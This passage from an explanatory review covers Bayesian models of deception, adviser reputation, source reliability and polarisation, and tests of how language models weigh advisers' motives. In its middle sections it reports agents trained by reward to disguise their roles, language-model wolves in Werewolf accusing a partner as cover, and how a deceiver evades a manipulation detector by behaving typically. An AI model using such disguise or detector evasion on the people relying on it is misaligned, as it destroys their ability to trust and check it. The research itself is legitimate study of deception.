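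If an opportunistic adviser is wrong 40% of the time, the buyer's confidence in its honesty falls from 50% to 5% within about ten messages on average. If it is wrong only 14% of the time, the same fall takes around 370 messages, even if the buyer knows to look for that rate. By then, the frequent liar has sent about 3 more false messages than an honest adviser would have, and the occasional liar about 15 more. *Dynamic Deception* (2016) finds a similar pattern in a more general model. When others can monitor an informed player only imperfectly, the player is tempted to use up its advantage gradually, and the expected time until the truth is fully revealed is infinite.

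The buyer can do better by recording who gained from each mistake. Say the honest adviser's errors favour its own pocket half the time, so that 5% of its messages are wrong in its favour and 5% are wrong to its cost. The opportunist is wrong to its own cost equally often, but wrong in its favour 35% of the time. A self-serving error now lowers the probability of honesty from 0.50 to 0.125, and an error that costs the adviser money doesn't lower it at all. The opportunist could make a few deliberate mistakes against its own interest to even out the record, but it would have to pay for them. (None of this helps a buyer who never learns which messages were wrong.)

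### Being honest most of the time

Some senders do not want to seem perfectly honest. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, consider an institution that makes regular announcements, such as a health agency that warns of an infectious disease. Precautions are worth taking for the public only when the risk is high, but the agency always wants people to take them. The agency may follow a fixed rule of always warning when the risk is high and sometimes warning when it is low. Or it may be strategic and only imitate an agency that follows the rule.

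Suppose the risk is high in 30% of weeks. People who knew the agency's rule would benefit from heeding its warnings as long as it issued false ones in fewer than three-sevenths of the low-risk weeks. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example faced the same limit but had to commit to a method in advance. Reputation can replace that commitment if the agency is patient enough.

Now suppose the rule produces false warnings in 20% of low-risk weeks. If people are at least 72% confident that the agency follows the rule, they should heed its warnings even if a strategic agency would issue one every week. Mathevet and colleagues find that a strategic agency with a very high reputation does warn every week, and that the public still trusts it. At 80% confidence, 54% of the agency's warnings would be right, just enough for people to heed them. The first false warning would lower the public's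 confidence to 44%, too low for a strategic agency to keep warning every week.

When its reputation is lower, the agency chooses at random between telling the truth and lying, and in nearly all the computed cases it tells the truth less often as its reputation improves. A receiver therefore can't assume that a sender with an excellent reputation will keep behaving as it did while earning that reputation. True warnings don't help the receiver tell the two kinds of agency apart, because both would have issued them. Similarly, good advice doesn't show that an adviser is benevolent if the advice earns the adviser a bonus.

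### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

A deceiver can also adapt within a single exchange by predicting how the receiver will interpret its message. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) begins with the Allied invasion of France in 1944, when the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, a set of slides on the same game, gives it simple payoffs. The table shows the Allies' gains, which equal the Germans' losses.

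| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the Allies first send a signal, true or false, about where they will land. A naive German command believes it. Allies who expect this will signal Normandy, attack Calais and gain 2.

A sceptical command assumes that the signal is a lie. When the Allies signal Normandy, it defends Calais, and the Allies lose 1.

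If the Allies expect the command to be sceptical, they can signal an attack on Calais and then carry it out. The command disbelieves the signal and sends its troops to Normandy, so the Allies gain 2 by telling the truth.

A command that foresees this double bluff should believe the signal, as the naive command did, but it will then lose to Allies who simply lie. Extra reasoning helps a receiver only if it ends up one step ahead of the sender, and reasoning further can leave it no better off than the naive command.

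The Allies don't need to know how deeply a particular command reasons. If 70% of commands would believe the signal and 30% would assume the opposite, falsely signalling an attack on Calais gains the Allies 1.1 on average, while signalling one truthfully loses them 0.1. Lying is better whenever more than half would believe the signal. Crawford finds that, in some leading cases, rational players exploit less rational ones without being fooled themselves. A careful receiver may therefore face many lies that would never work on it, because the sender is targeting others.

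The real Allies chose a feint that would be worth only 1 against a commander who believed it, when the opposite plan would have been worth 2. But a German commander who thought about Allied interests would already have expected an attack on Calais, the bigger prize, and the feint confirmed that expectation. Reasoning about the sender's interests can make a receiver easier to deceive if the sender knows the receiver is doing it.

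The surest protection against deception is to ignore the message. *Lying and deception in games* points out that deception is possible only if the receiver is open to influence. If the Germans defended Calais with a probability of 60% whatever the Allies signalled, the Allies could expect to gain just 0.2 from attacking either place. The Germans lose nothing by ignoring the signal here, but only because the two sides' interests are completely opposed.

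In *Designing and Detecting Lies by Reasoning About Other Agents* (2023), Oey, Schachner and Vul found that people adjusted how extreme their lies were to what a receiver was likely to find plausible. The liars did so even when the receiver's beliefs about the situation differed from their own, so they weren't relying only on what they would have believed themselves.

Software agents can also become deceptive and sceptical without being designed to. Alon, Schulz, Rosenschein and Dayan simulated a buyer and a seller in *A (Dis-)Information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023). The seller can learn the buyer's preferences from its choices and use them to its own advantage. Both agents only try to maximise their reward, but each has a model of the other. A buyer that anticipates the seller's inference makes choices that reveal less about its preferences, and if the seller expects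 this, it reinterprets those choices or disregards them.

A receiver that reasons less deeply than the sender is in a weak position because it can't represent the sender's strategy. *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024), by Alon and colleagues, proposes a defence that doesn't require the receiver to work out that strategy. The receiver checks whether what it observes is statistically typical of any sender it can imagine. If not, it stops relying on its model and switches to a policy that makes exploiting it unprofitable. In simulations of two games, one with mixed motives and one with opposed interests, this reduced exploitation by more sophisticated agents. However, a deceiver that knows about the defence can avoid triggering it by behaving typically enough. The defence also can't distinguish an enemy from a harmless but unusual sender.

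### Training agents to disguise their roles

Developers can train an agent to mislead observers by rewarding it for doing so. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) is an early example. In the paper's game, four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of a map, one red player tries to find and kill him, and one green player cuts wood. The blue players know only their own role. Players can't talk, so they have to judge each other by how they move and shoot.

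The red player received a bonus for actions that would lower the others' belief in its true role. The size of the bonus was −log(ρ), where

ρ = probability of this action from a red player / probability of this action from a player whose role is unknown

Suppose a red player would take some action 60% of the time, and the observers, given their current beliefs about roles, would expect it 20% of the time. Then ρ is 3, the action is evidence that the player is red, and the bonus is about −1.1. If red would take the action 10% of the time and the observers expect it 30% of the time, the bonus is about +1.1. The sender is therefore optimising against the observers' Bayesian reasoning.

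The red player can't see what the others have seen, so it has to estimate what each of them expects red to do in each role. Aitchison and colleagues stopped at this level of recursion because other researchers had already run simulations and found limited benefit in going deeper.

By the end of training, blue players gave an average probability of 0.617 to the other players' true roles when they faced a red player trained with the bonus, and 0.707 when they faced one trained without it. A player who knew only how many players have each role, and didn't watch the game, would give 0.659. The researchers conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse off than if blue had observed nothing. This conclusion is uncertain because each group had only four training runs, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.617 (plus or minus 0.08) includes 0.659.

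Hiding its role helped red only a little, raising its average score from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10. Without the bonus, red players didn't learn to deceive. Green players learned to deceive even though they weren't rewarded for it. The researchers suspect that once red had learned to pass for green, green players had to look like something else to avoid blue's hostility.

More recent work on hidden roles, such as the Avalon study by Saad and colleagues, tends to use language models, which can argue about their behaviour as well as disguise it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tactic from Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to vote out hidden wolves. One wolf truthfully accuses another. The group eliminates the accused wolf and concludes that the accuser must be a villager.

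In the game Werewolf, accusing a wolf is stronger evidence that the accuser is a villager when fewer wolves know to accuse each other as a disguise. If a villager would accuse a particular wolf 30% of the time and a fellow wolf would do so 5% of the time, the accusation multiplies the odds that the accuser is a villager by 6. If wolves learn to accuse each other as often as villagers accuse them, the accusation provides no evidence about the accuser's role. Wolves lose a partner when they use this trick, which limits how often they can use it.

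Li and colleagues present this as an illustration, not an experiment. They also point out that defending against it by explicit recursion is limited in practice, because the computation required grows exponentially with depth. A receiver that considers ten possible kinds of player at each of three levels has 1,000 combinations to evaluate, even before it considers what the players might say.

### What suspicion costs

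A receiver that expects every sender to be cunning will suspect even those who aren't trying to deceive it. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024), Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated agents that reasoned more deeply than their partners. These agents came to believe that ordinary behaviour was part of a malicious trick, and they lost reward by acting on that belief. This happened only when they assumed that their partner's actions were intentional. Agents that allowed for the possibility that some behaviour has no purpose were less likely to see a purpose that wasn't there.

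Suspicion also changes what honest senders say. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studies an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but knows that some other advisers are biased. In the laptop example, a biased adviser always recommends the sponsored laptop, A. An honest adviser reports its real opinion, which is right 90% of the time. The buyer initially thinks its adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased, and later learns whether A was the better laptop.

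| What the adviser said | What the buyer finds out | Probability that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| A is not the better laptop | Either result | 100% |
| A is the better laptop | This was right | 47% |
| A is the better laptop | This was wrong | 9% |

Recommending A damages the adviser's reputation even when the recommendation is correct. This matters to an honest adviser who expects the buyer to come back, because a buyer who thinks the adviser is biased will discount its advice next time. The adviser may therefore recommend against A while believing that A is better. It does this for the buyer's sake, so that the buyer will still listen to its advice on the next decision.

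The temptation to misreport isn't necessarily strong. With these numbers and Morris's squared losses, the honest adviser would misreport only if the next decision mattered about 14 times as much as the present one. But when reputation matters enough, the honest adviser criticises A so often that criticism no longer distinguishes the two kinds of adviser, and in the only remaining equilibrium the buyer learns nothing from either. Concern for reputation also weakens the usual case for giving extra credit to advice against the sender's interest, because an adviser who turns down a commission may sincerely prefer the other laptop or may be protecting its reputation.

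Morris separates three effects of judging advisers by what they say. Biased advisers moderate their advice to avoid suspicion, and the buyer learns something about whether its adviser is biased, both of which help the buyer. But honest advisers also hold back information the buyer would have wanted. Any of the three effects can outweigh the others, so a buyer would sometimes do better to promise in advance not to hold today's recommendation against the adviser tomorrow, provided the adviser had some reason to believe the promise.

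## Judging sources when the truth is never revealed

A buyer who eventually learns which laptop was better can keep a record of an adviser's errors. Often, though, the receiver never finds out the truth and has only the message and what it already believed. The message can still reveal something about its source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money, which may make you worry about the sender if it comes from a family member, but suspect a scam if it comes from an acquaintance.

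Suppose one person in ten is in need. A family member texts to ask for money 80% of the time when in need and 8% of the time otherwise, and an acquaintance is a tenth as likely to ask in either case. A genuine request is equally strong evidence of need from either person, with a likelihood ratio of 10. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the text comes from a scammer, who always asks. The probability of a scam is 6% if the text appears to come from the family member and 40% if it appears to come from the acquaintance, because genuine requests from the acquaintance are much rarer.

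### Updating a claim and its source together

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model a receiver who has to judge a claim and its source at the same time. The source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and the receiver doesn't know which.

Suppose a buyer is 80% confident of H, the claim that a certain laptop works properly. A reviewer then reports that the laptop is faulty. The reviewer is equally likely to be truthful or to answer by tossing a coin.

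Chance of this report if H is true: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Chance of this report if H is false: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Probability of H after the report: (0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.57

The report lowers the buyer's confidence in both the laptop and the reviewer, whose probability of being truthful falls from 0.50 to 0.29. The buyer had thought the laptop was probably sound, in which case a truthful reviewer would have said so.

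Now suppose an untruthful reviewer is a partisan, perhaps working for a rival manufacturer, who always says the laptop is faulty. The chance of the report is 0.5 if H is true and 1 if H is false, so the probability of H falls only to 0.67. The table shows what happens if the reviewer keeps repeating the claim.

| Reports of "faulty" | H, if the alternative is a random source | Reviewer truthful | H, if the alternative is a partisan | Reviewer truthful |
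|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

A reviewer who tossed a coin each time would say "faulty" five times in a row only once in 32 attempts, so persistence suggests that the reviewer is truthful rather than random. After the first claim, though, repetition doesn't help the buyer tell a truthful reviewer from a partisan, because a partisan would say "faulty" all five times, and so would a truthful reviewer of a faulty laptop.

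Whether repetition is evidence therefore depends on what the buyer assumes about the reviewer's interests. Assuming a random source makes repetition persuasive, which helps anyone running a campaign, although it may look like the neutral choice for a buyer who knows nothing about the reviewer. Even a modest suspicion of partisanship limits the effect. If the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the reviewer is truthful, 25% that it is random and 25% that it is a partisan, no amount of repetition can push H below 0.57.

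The direction of the bias matters too. If an untruthful reviewer would always praise the laptop, a single report that it is faulty is conclusive, because only a truthful reviewer would say so. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, consider a source that may have a fixed bias in an unknown direction. If either direction is equally likely, one report lowers H to 0.57, as with the random source, but later reports add no information.

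These results depend on the buyer assessing all the reports together. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares this with updating step by step, in which the receiver carries forward only its latest confidence in the claim and in the source. After one report of "faulty", the two are linked, because the reviewer can be truthful only if the laptop is faulty. A buyer who keeps only the two separate numbers loses that link. In the partisan case, the buyer's confidence in H would fall to 0.63 after the second report and eventually to about 0.60, so the partisan would gain a little by repeating the report.

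Assessing everything together also has drawbacks. The receiver has to store every report and recalculate whenever a new one arrives, which Merdes and colleagues consider unrealistic for people. They also object that the receiver's initial trust in the source never stops affecting the conclusion. A buyer who began 90% confident that the possible partisan was truthful would end up assigning H a probability of 0.29, while one who began 10% confident would end up at 0.78. Hearing the claim a hundred more times would not bring the two probabilities closer together.

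### Whether judging sources by plausibility helps

The buyer in these examples trusts a source less when it says something implausible. This seems sensible, and experiments suggest that people do it. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to test whether lowering trust in this way makes beliefs more accurate.

They used a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which a source's reliability can lie anywhere between 0, for a source that is always wrong, and 1, for one that is always right. The receiver spreads its belief over this whole range. After a report in favour of H, it updates its confidence in H by

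new P(H) = M·P(H) / [M·P(H) + (1 − M)·(1 − P(H))]

where M is its average estimate of the source's reliability. It then raises M if it found the report plausible and lowers M if it didn't.

Each simulated receiver got ten reports from one source. The researchers varied how often H was true and varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They ran each combination 1,000 times. The receiver started with an average trust of two-thirds. A comparison receiver assumed that the source was right 66% of the time, whatever it reported. The researchers scored both receivers by the squared difference between their final confidence in H and the truth.

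When the receivers began by giving H a probability of 0.5, adjusting trust made almost no difference to accuracy. Merdes and colleagues found the same with a step-by-step version of the model by Bovens and Hartmann. A fixed guess about a source's reliability does well because a wrong guess usually changes how confident the receiver is without changing whether it believes H. If seven of ten reports favour H, a receiver who assumes 66% reliability ends up 93% confident in H, while one who correctly assumes 75% ends up 99% confident.

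None of these receivers could cope with a source that was wrong most of the time. Suppose H is true, the source always lies, and the receiver starts by giving H a probability of 0.5. The first lie makes H seem less likely, so the next lie sounds more plausible. After three lies, the receiver gives H a probability of 0.10, and its trust in the liar has risen from 0.67 to 0.75. Starting with an average trust of 0.5 wouldn't help in Olsson's model, because the receiver would then learn nothing from the source.

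When the researchers told receivers how often H was true, those using Olsson's model estimated reliability much better, particularly if H was nearly always true or nearly always false. But their accuracy improved only in some cases, mostly with sources that were usually wrong. With reliable sources and extreme base rates, they relied so heavily on their expectations that they virtually ignored the reports, and they did worse than the receiver with fixed trust. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, concludes that the strategy fails systematically under unfavorable conditions but can beat a fixed guess if the receiver's background knowledge is accurate enough.

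The simulated receivers knew nothing about what their sources wanted, so they lacked the kind of evidence a laptop buyer has when he knows that a reviewer works for a rival company. That evidence about the reviewer doesn't depend on the buyer's opinion of the laptop.

### How receivers come to disagree about the same source

Two buyers hear the same review, which says that a laptop is faulty. Beforehand, one was 80% confident that the laptop was sound and the other was 20% confident. Both thought the reviewer was equally likely to be truthful or a partisan who always says "faulty". After the review, the first buyer thinks there is a 17% chance that the reviewer is truthful, and the second thinks there is a 44% chance. Neither has made a mistake, and no further review of this laptop from the same person will reduce the gap.

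Their disagreement can then spread to subjects they used to agree on. Suppose both buyers are undecided about a printer, and the reviewer calls it faulty, as the reviewer would also do if partisan. The first buyer's confidence in the printer falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and the second's to 0.36. Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) describes a mathematical model of this process, which it calls source filtering. In the model, a population quickly splits into two camps that disagree on almost everything, including unrelated topics.

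In Olsson's model, a receiver whose average trust in a source has dropped below one half expects the source to be wrong more often than right, so it takes the source's message as evidence for the opposite. Suppose a receiver starts with 0.95 confidence in H and an average trust of two-thirds, and the source denies H three times. If the receiver updates after each denial, its confidence in H falls to 0.90 after the first, stays at 0.90 after the second and rises to 0.92 after the third, while its trust falls to 0.37 by the end. A receiver that began undecided about H, with the same initial trust, would end with 0.10 confidence in H and a trust of 0.75.

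In this example, the rebound comes from the step-by-step shortcut. If the confident receiver assessed all three reports together, its confidence in H would fall with each report and end at 0.83. An agent that grows more convinced of something each time a source denies it should therefore check whether it is still accounting properly for the source's earlier reports.

In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) argues that polarisation can be rational. He discusses a study by Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel in which all 285 kinds of simulated group polarised to some degree. They blamed the agents' inability to use evidence about the quality of their own evidence, but Olsson shows that giving agents this ability in the way they proposed doesn't prevent polarisation. He attributes polarisation to agents judging sources by the plausibility of their claims while allowing that a source may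 be systematically wrong. However, Pallavicini and colleagues found that groups still polarised, though more slowly, when no agents updated their trust.

*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) separated the effects of trust updating from those of communication. Its networks had 30, 60 or 90 agents, who all began undecided about one claim. Agents occasionally received evidence from the world that was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. They could tell their neighbours what they believed once they were more than 80% confident. Each agent had a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated.

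Adjusting trust again made little difference to accuracy but increased polarisation. The researchers counted a group as polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9% confident that the claim was true and at least one other was equally confident that it was false. This never happened among shadow agents with fixed trust, but it did among those that adjusted their trust. Communication also caused polarisation, and combining it with trust adjustment could produce more polarisation than their separate effects would suggest, particularly in larger networks. The definition is easy to meet because it requires only one extremist on each side, but the pattern held when the researchers instead measured the widest gap between agents' beliefs.

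A receiver's own judgement can cause the same trouble if it is slightly biased. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model people who never learn the truth and who judge news sources by comparing them with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. Suppose someone's reasoning has a correlation of 0.10 with the truth and 0.05 with a party's line. A source that just repeats the party line, and is therefore uninformative, will agree with their reasoning half as much as a perfect source would. The person will conclude that this source has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. If their own reasoning had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, the same bias would make the source's correlation seem to be only 0.1.

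Small biases therefore do the most harm to people who have little ability to judge for themselves. Gentzkow and colleagues also find that following diverse sources doesn't necessarily help, because people judge them all with the same bias.

### When several sources agree

Agreement between sources is better evidence when their errors are independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats sources as independent if, given the facts, one source's report doesn't depend on the others'. In the earlier example, the buyer was 80% confident that the laptop was sound. The next table shows that buyer's confidence after five reports of "faulty".

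| Where the five reports come from | H, if untruthful reviewers are random | H, if untruthful reviewers are partisans |
|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers, each truthful or not independently | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| One reviewer, five times | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| One reviewer, copied by four others | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Five reviewers who are all truthful or all in a rival's pay | does not apply | 0.67 |

Copied reports add no evidence beyond the original. A buyer may spot copying from shared wording or mistakes. Shared interests are harder to see, because five reviewers paid by a rival could write different reviews without contacting one another. To judge whether the reviewers' agreement is evidence, the buyer has to ask who benefits from each review as well as who copied whom.

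Treating copied reports as independent can make a group certain of something that none of its members has checked. Olsson describes an earlier simulation of 1,000 networks whose members trusted each other and leaned only slightly towards a claim. Nobody received outside information, yet after ten rounds of talking almost everyone was fully convinced.

A second source isn't always better than hearing from the same one again, however. Bovens and Hartmann find that repetition by one source is stronger evidence when

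(1 − a)(1 − r) > ½

where r is the chance that a source is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one would make this particular report at random. If both are 0.1, two matching reports from one source have a likelihood ratio of about 12, and matching reports from two sources have a ratio of only 4.5. A random source would hardly ever make such an unusual report twice, so the repetition shows that the source is probably reliable.

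This exception depends on unreliable sources being random. Claveau and Grenier prove that if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead, reports from two fully independent sources always provide more support than two from the same source. But *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) finds that when sources are only partially independent, a little more independence doesn't always mean stronger support, even with biased sources.

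More good news from one source can also make its claims less convincing. Suppose a buyer gives a laptop an even chance of having had a careful owner. Careful owners keep the original box 30% of the time and the receipt 30% of the time, and careless owners keep each 10% of the time. The seller is equally likely to be truthful or to claim every good sign regardless of the truth. When the seller mentions the box, the buyer's confidence in a careful owner rises to 54%. When the seller also mentions the receipt, it drops to 52%. A truthful seller could claim both in only one case in twenty, so the buyer is now 95% sure that the seller would claim both whether or not they were true.

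### Senders with opposed interests

If shared interests make agreement worthless, a receiver might look for sources whose interests conflict. In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan modeled two experts who know the truth and advise a decision maker one after the other. The decision maker must choose a single number, such as how much to spend on a repair. If both experts want the decision maker to overspend, hearing both is never better than hearing one, since neither has much reason to correct the other's exaggeration. If one wants overspending and the other underspending, consulting both always helps. A single round of advice still can't reveal everything, but adding a chance for rebuttal may.

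Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two experts can reveal everything, however strong their biases, if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a laptop needs work on its battery and its screen. Shop A makes its money on batteries and wants the buyer to spend too much on the battery, but it has no reason to want the wrong amount spent on the screen. Shop B makes its money on screens and is biased only about the screen. The buyer can ask A only about the screen and B only about the battery, and both will tell the truth.

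Each shop doesn't have to be biased on only one repair, since a shop that is equally biased on both can still credibly compare them. But the two shops' biases must point along different lines, and Battaglini's result also assumes that any combination of amounts is possible.

Collusion undoes this. In the earlier repair-shop model with squared losses, each shop has a loss of 0.01 when both are honest. If A exaggerates the screen repair by 0.05 as a favour to B, and B exaggerates the battery repair by 0.05 in return, each shop's loss falls to 0.005, and the buyer overspends on both repairs. The bargain is fragile because each shop would do even better by accepting the favour and not returning it. It would hold if the shops had one owner, or if they dealt with each other often enough to punish cheating. A buyer who relies on opposed advisers therefore has to find out whether they are really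 separate businesses, which their advice won't reveal.

### Scoring reports against each other

A market could pay for honest reviews, but it can't pay for accuracy if nobody ever establishes which laptops are good. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes *peer prediction*, which scores each review by how well it predicts another reviewer's report.

Suppose 80% of laptop models are sound. Buyers of a sound model have a good experience 90% of the time, and buyers of a poor one 40% of the time. A buyer who has had a bad experience should still put the probability that another buyer of the same model had a good one at 0.60, because sound models are common. If the market simply paid reviewers for agreeing, this buyer would do best to write "good".

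Under peer prediction, the market turns each review into a forecast. A buyer who reports "good" is in effect forecasting an 85% chance that the next buyer will also report "good", and one who reports "bad" is forecasting 60%. The market then compares the forecast with the next buyer's review and pays

score = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

where the outcome is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". The buyer with the bad experience believes that the true chance is 60%, so an honest review earns 0.76 on average and a false "good" earns 0.70. Honesty is the best policy if the other buyer is honest too.

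The reviewers could also all write "good" whatever happened. Each would then earn 0.98, compared with an average of 0.85 when everyone is honest. Nobody would gain by being the only honest reviewer, and the reviews would contain no information. Everyone writing "bad" is also stable, though each reviewer would earn only 0.64. Honesty is therefore one possible outcome of the scheme, but the reviewers could agree on a more profitable one.

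Peer prediction also fails when a reviewer can gain more from lying than the scheme takes away. In this example, a reviewer who falsely reports "good" loses 0.0625 points. If a full score of 1 is worth $10, that is about 63 cents, so a seller could buy a false review for a dollar. To outweigh a $5 bribe, a full score would have to be worth more than $80. Peer prediction suits reviewers who don't much care what others believe, so it is least useful against the interested senders who cause most of the trouble.

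The market in this example also needs to know how common sound models are and how often they please their buyers. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this by asking each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. A respondent scores well if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = log(actual share giving this answer / predicted share)

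Respondents earn further points for accurate predictions. Suppose the laptop model is poor, so 60% of its buyers report "bad". Buyers with bad experiences predict that 40% will report "bad", and those with good experiences predict 15%. Prelec's method takes the geometric average of all the buyers' predictions, which is 27%. Everyone who answered "bad" scores log(0.60/0.27), or 0.80, and everyone who answered "good" scores −0.55.

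The method works because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. A buyer with a bad laptop expects "bad" to be a more common answer than other buyers predict, even if they think most people will answer "good". Answering honestly is therefore the best strategy even for someone who expects to be in the minority, as long as the others are honest. But the truth serum rewards sincere answers even when they are wrong, as they would be if a faulty battery gauge misled all the buyers into reporting "good".

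Researchers have recently used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, tasks for which reliable reference answers are often unavailable. When the scoring models were much weaker than the models they assessed, peer-prediction scores indicated honesty better than the verdicts of a weak model acting as a judge. A weak judge may accept a persuasive falsehood, whereas peer prediction evaluates answers only by how they relate to one another. The method therefore depends on the models not sharing the same mistakes, which is hard to guarantee if they learned from similar data.

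### A simulated society with no outside check

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) models a society of agents who talk only about their own and each other's honesty and are never told who was right. Each agent lies at its own fixed rate and tries to earn a reputation for honesty. In each conversation, two agents exchange statements about the honesty of one agent, either a third party or one of the two.

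An agent summarises its opinion of each other agent with two numbers, which work roughly like counts of honest and dishonest statements. An agent with three apparently honest statements and one apparent lie would have an estimated honesty of (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 2), or 67%. The agent doesn't remember the statements themselves, so it can't reassess them if it later changes its opinion of the speaker.

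The agents have few clues for judging whether a statement is honest. They know when they are lying, and most of them "blush" in 10% of their lies. Such an agent has about a 35% chance of telling ten lies without blushing. Otherwise, agents judge a statement mostly by the speaker's reputation and by how well it fits what they already believe. Liars exploit this by keeping track of what each listener thinks and repeating it with slight changes that promote agents who speak well of the liar and discredit those who don't.

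Enßlin and colleagues report that echo chambers, self-deception, frozen group opinions and "deception symbiosis" emerged among the agents. They attribute these effects to the information that agents lose when they compress what they hear into only a few numbers. The agents are deliberately simple, and the researchers warn that some of the effects may be artefacts of their modelling choices.

The liars' tactic would work on any receiver that trusts sources because they sound plausible. Suppose a source comments on five unrelated topics and each time says what the receiver already believed with 80% confidence. If the receiver thinks the source is equally likely to be truthful or random, these five comments raise the probability that it is truthful from 50% to 91%, even though the source gave up nothing by agreeing. If the receiver thinks the source is equally likely to be truthful or a flatterer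 who always says what the receiver wants to hear, the same comments lower that probability to 25%, because a truthful source would probably have disagreed at least once.

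## How well language models weigh a speaker's motives

A purchasing agent that runs on a language model judges an adviser's recommendation by reading it, rather than by solving equations about the adviser's bonus. Researchers have therefore begun giving language models the tests that psychologists devised for people. Models can do well when the experimenter states who gains what, but they do much worse when they have to identify this in ordinary text.

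### Advice and overheard answers

Wu and colleagues first tested whether a model treats deliberate advice differently from information nobody meant to share. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a game that Watson and Morgan had used with people. Each image shows a mixture of blue and yellow circles, and the player estimates how many more there are of one colour than the other. Player 1 gets 20 easy images. Player 2 gets 20 harder images with the same answers, makes a guess, and then sees either a number that Player 1 chose to send as advice or Player 1's own answer, which Player 2 has "spied". Player 2 can then revise its guess. The payoffs range from cooperative, where both players win if either is right, to competitive, where only the player with more correct answers wins.

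Both models moved further towards a spied answer than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the payoffs were cooperative, and they reacted to the payoffs more strongly than people did. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, they moved more than 60% of the way towards Player 1's number in three out of four cases, compared with a little over a third of the way for people.

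Wu and colleagues suggest that models may become too trusting when they reason in writing. But Player 1 had the easier images, and the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time, so a large shift toward Player 1's answers may have been sensible. Human behaviour is also a doubtful standard for this game, which Watson and Morgan used to study why people make too little use of what others know.

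### Sixteen combinations of adviser and bonus

The second experiment used the credit card, house and medicine vignettes that Oktar and colleagues had given to people, again with all 16 combinations of adviser and bonus. In some prompts the language model received the advice itself, and in others it helped a user who had received it.

The researchers asked each language model how good the recommended option was. In separate conversations, they asked how much it trusted each adviser and how much each bonus would matter to the adviser. They then put the trust and bonus ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the language model's ratings of the recommended option. The table gives average correlations for all ten language models.

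| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
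| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Newer models have superseded all ten, so these figures describe the systems of 2024 and early 2025.

The large models without built-in reasoning came closest to both standards. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, matched them less closely. DeepSeek-R1 correlated with the rational model at 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but at −0.14 when it was helping a user, as a purchasing agent does. Some of the gap between the two groups of models may be noise, because the researchers ran the reasoning models only 10 times per condition and most of the others 40 times.

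The first column of correlations measures whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another. A model that wrongly judged neighbours to be completely trustworthy could still score well if it then believed what they said. As in the human studies, a high correlation doesn't show that the model discounts claims by the right amount, and the vignettes made the bonuses hard to miss.

### Three hundred sponsorships

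To test language models on ordinary text, Wu and colleagues removed the brand and product names from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then rated how good each product was, how much the channel gained from the deal, and how much viewers could trust the channel to look after their interests.

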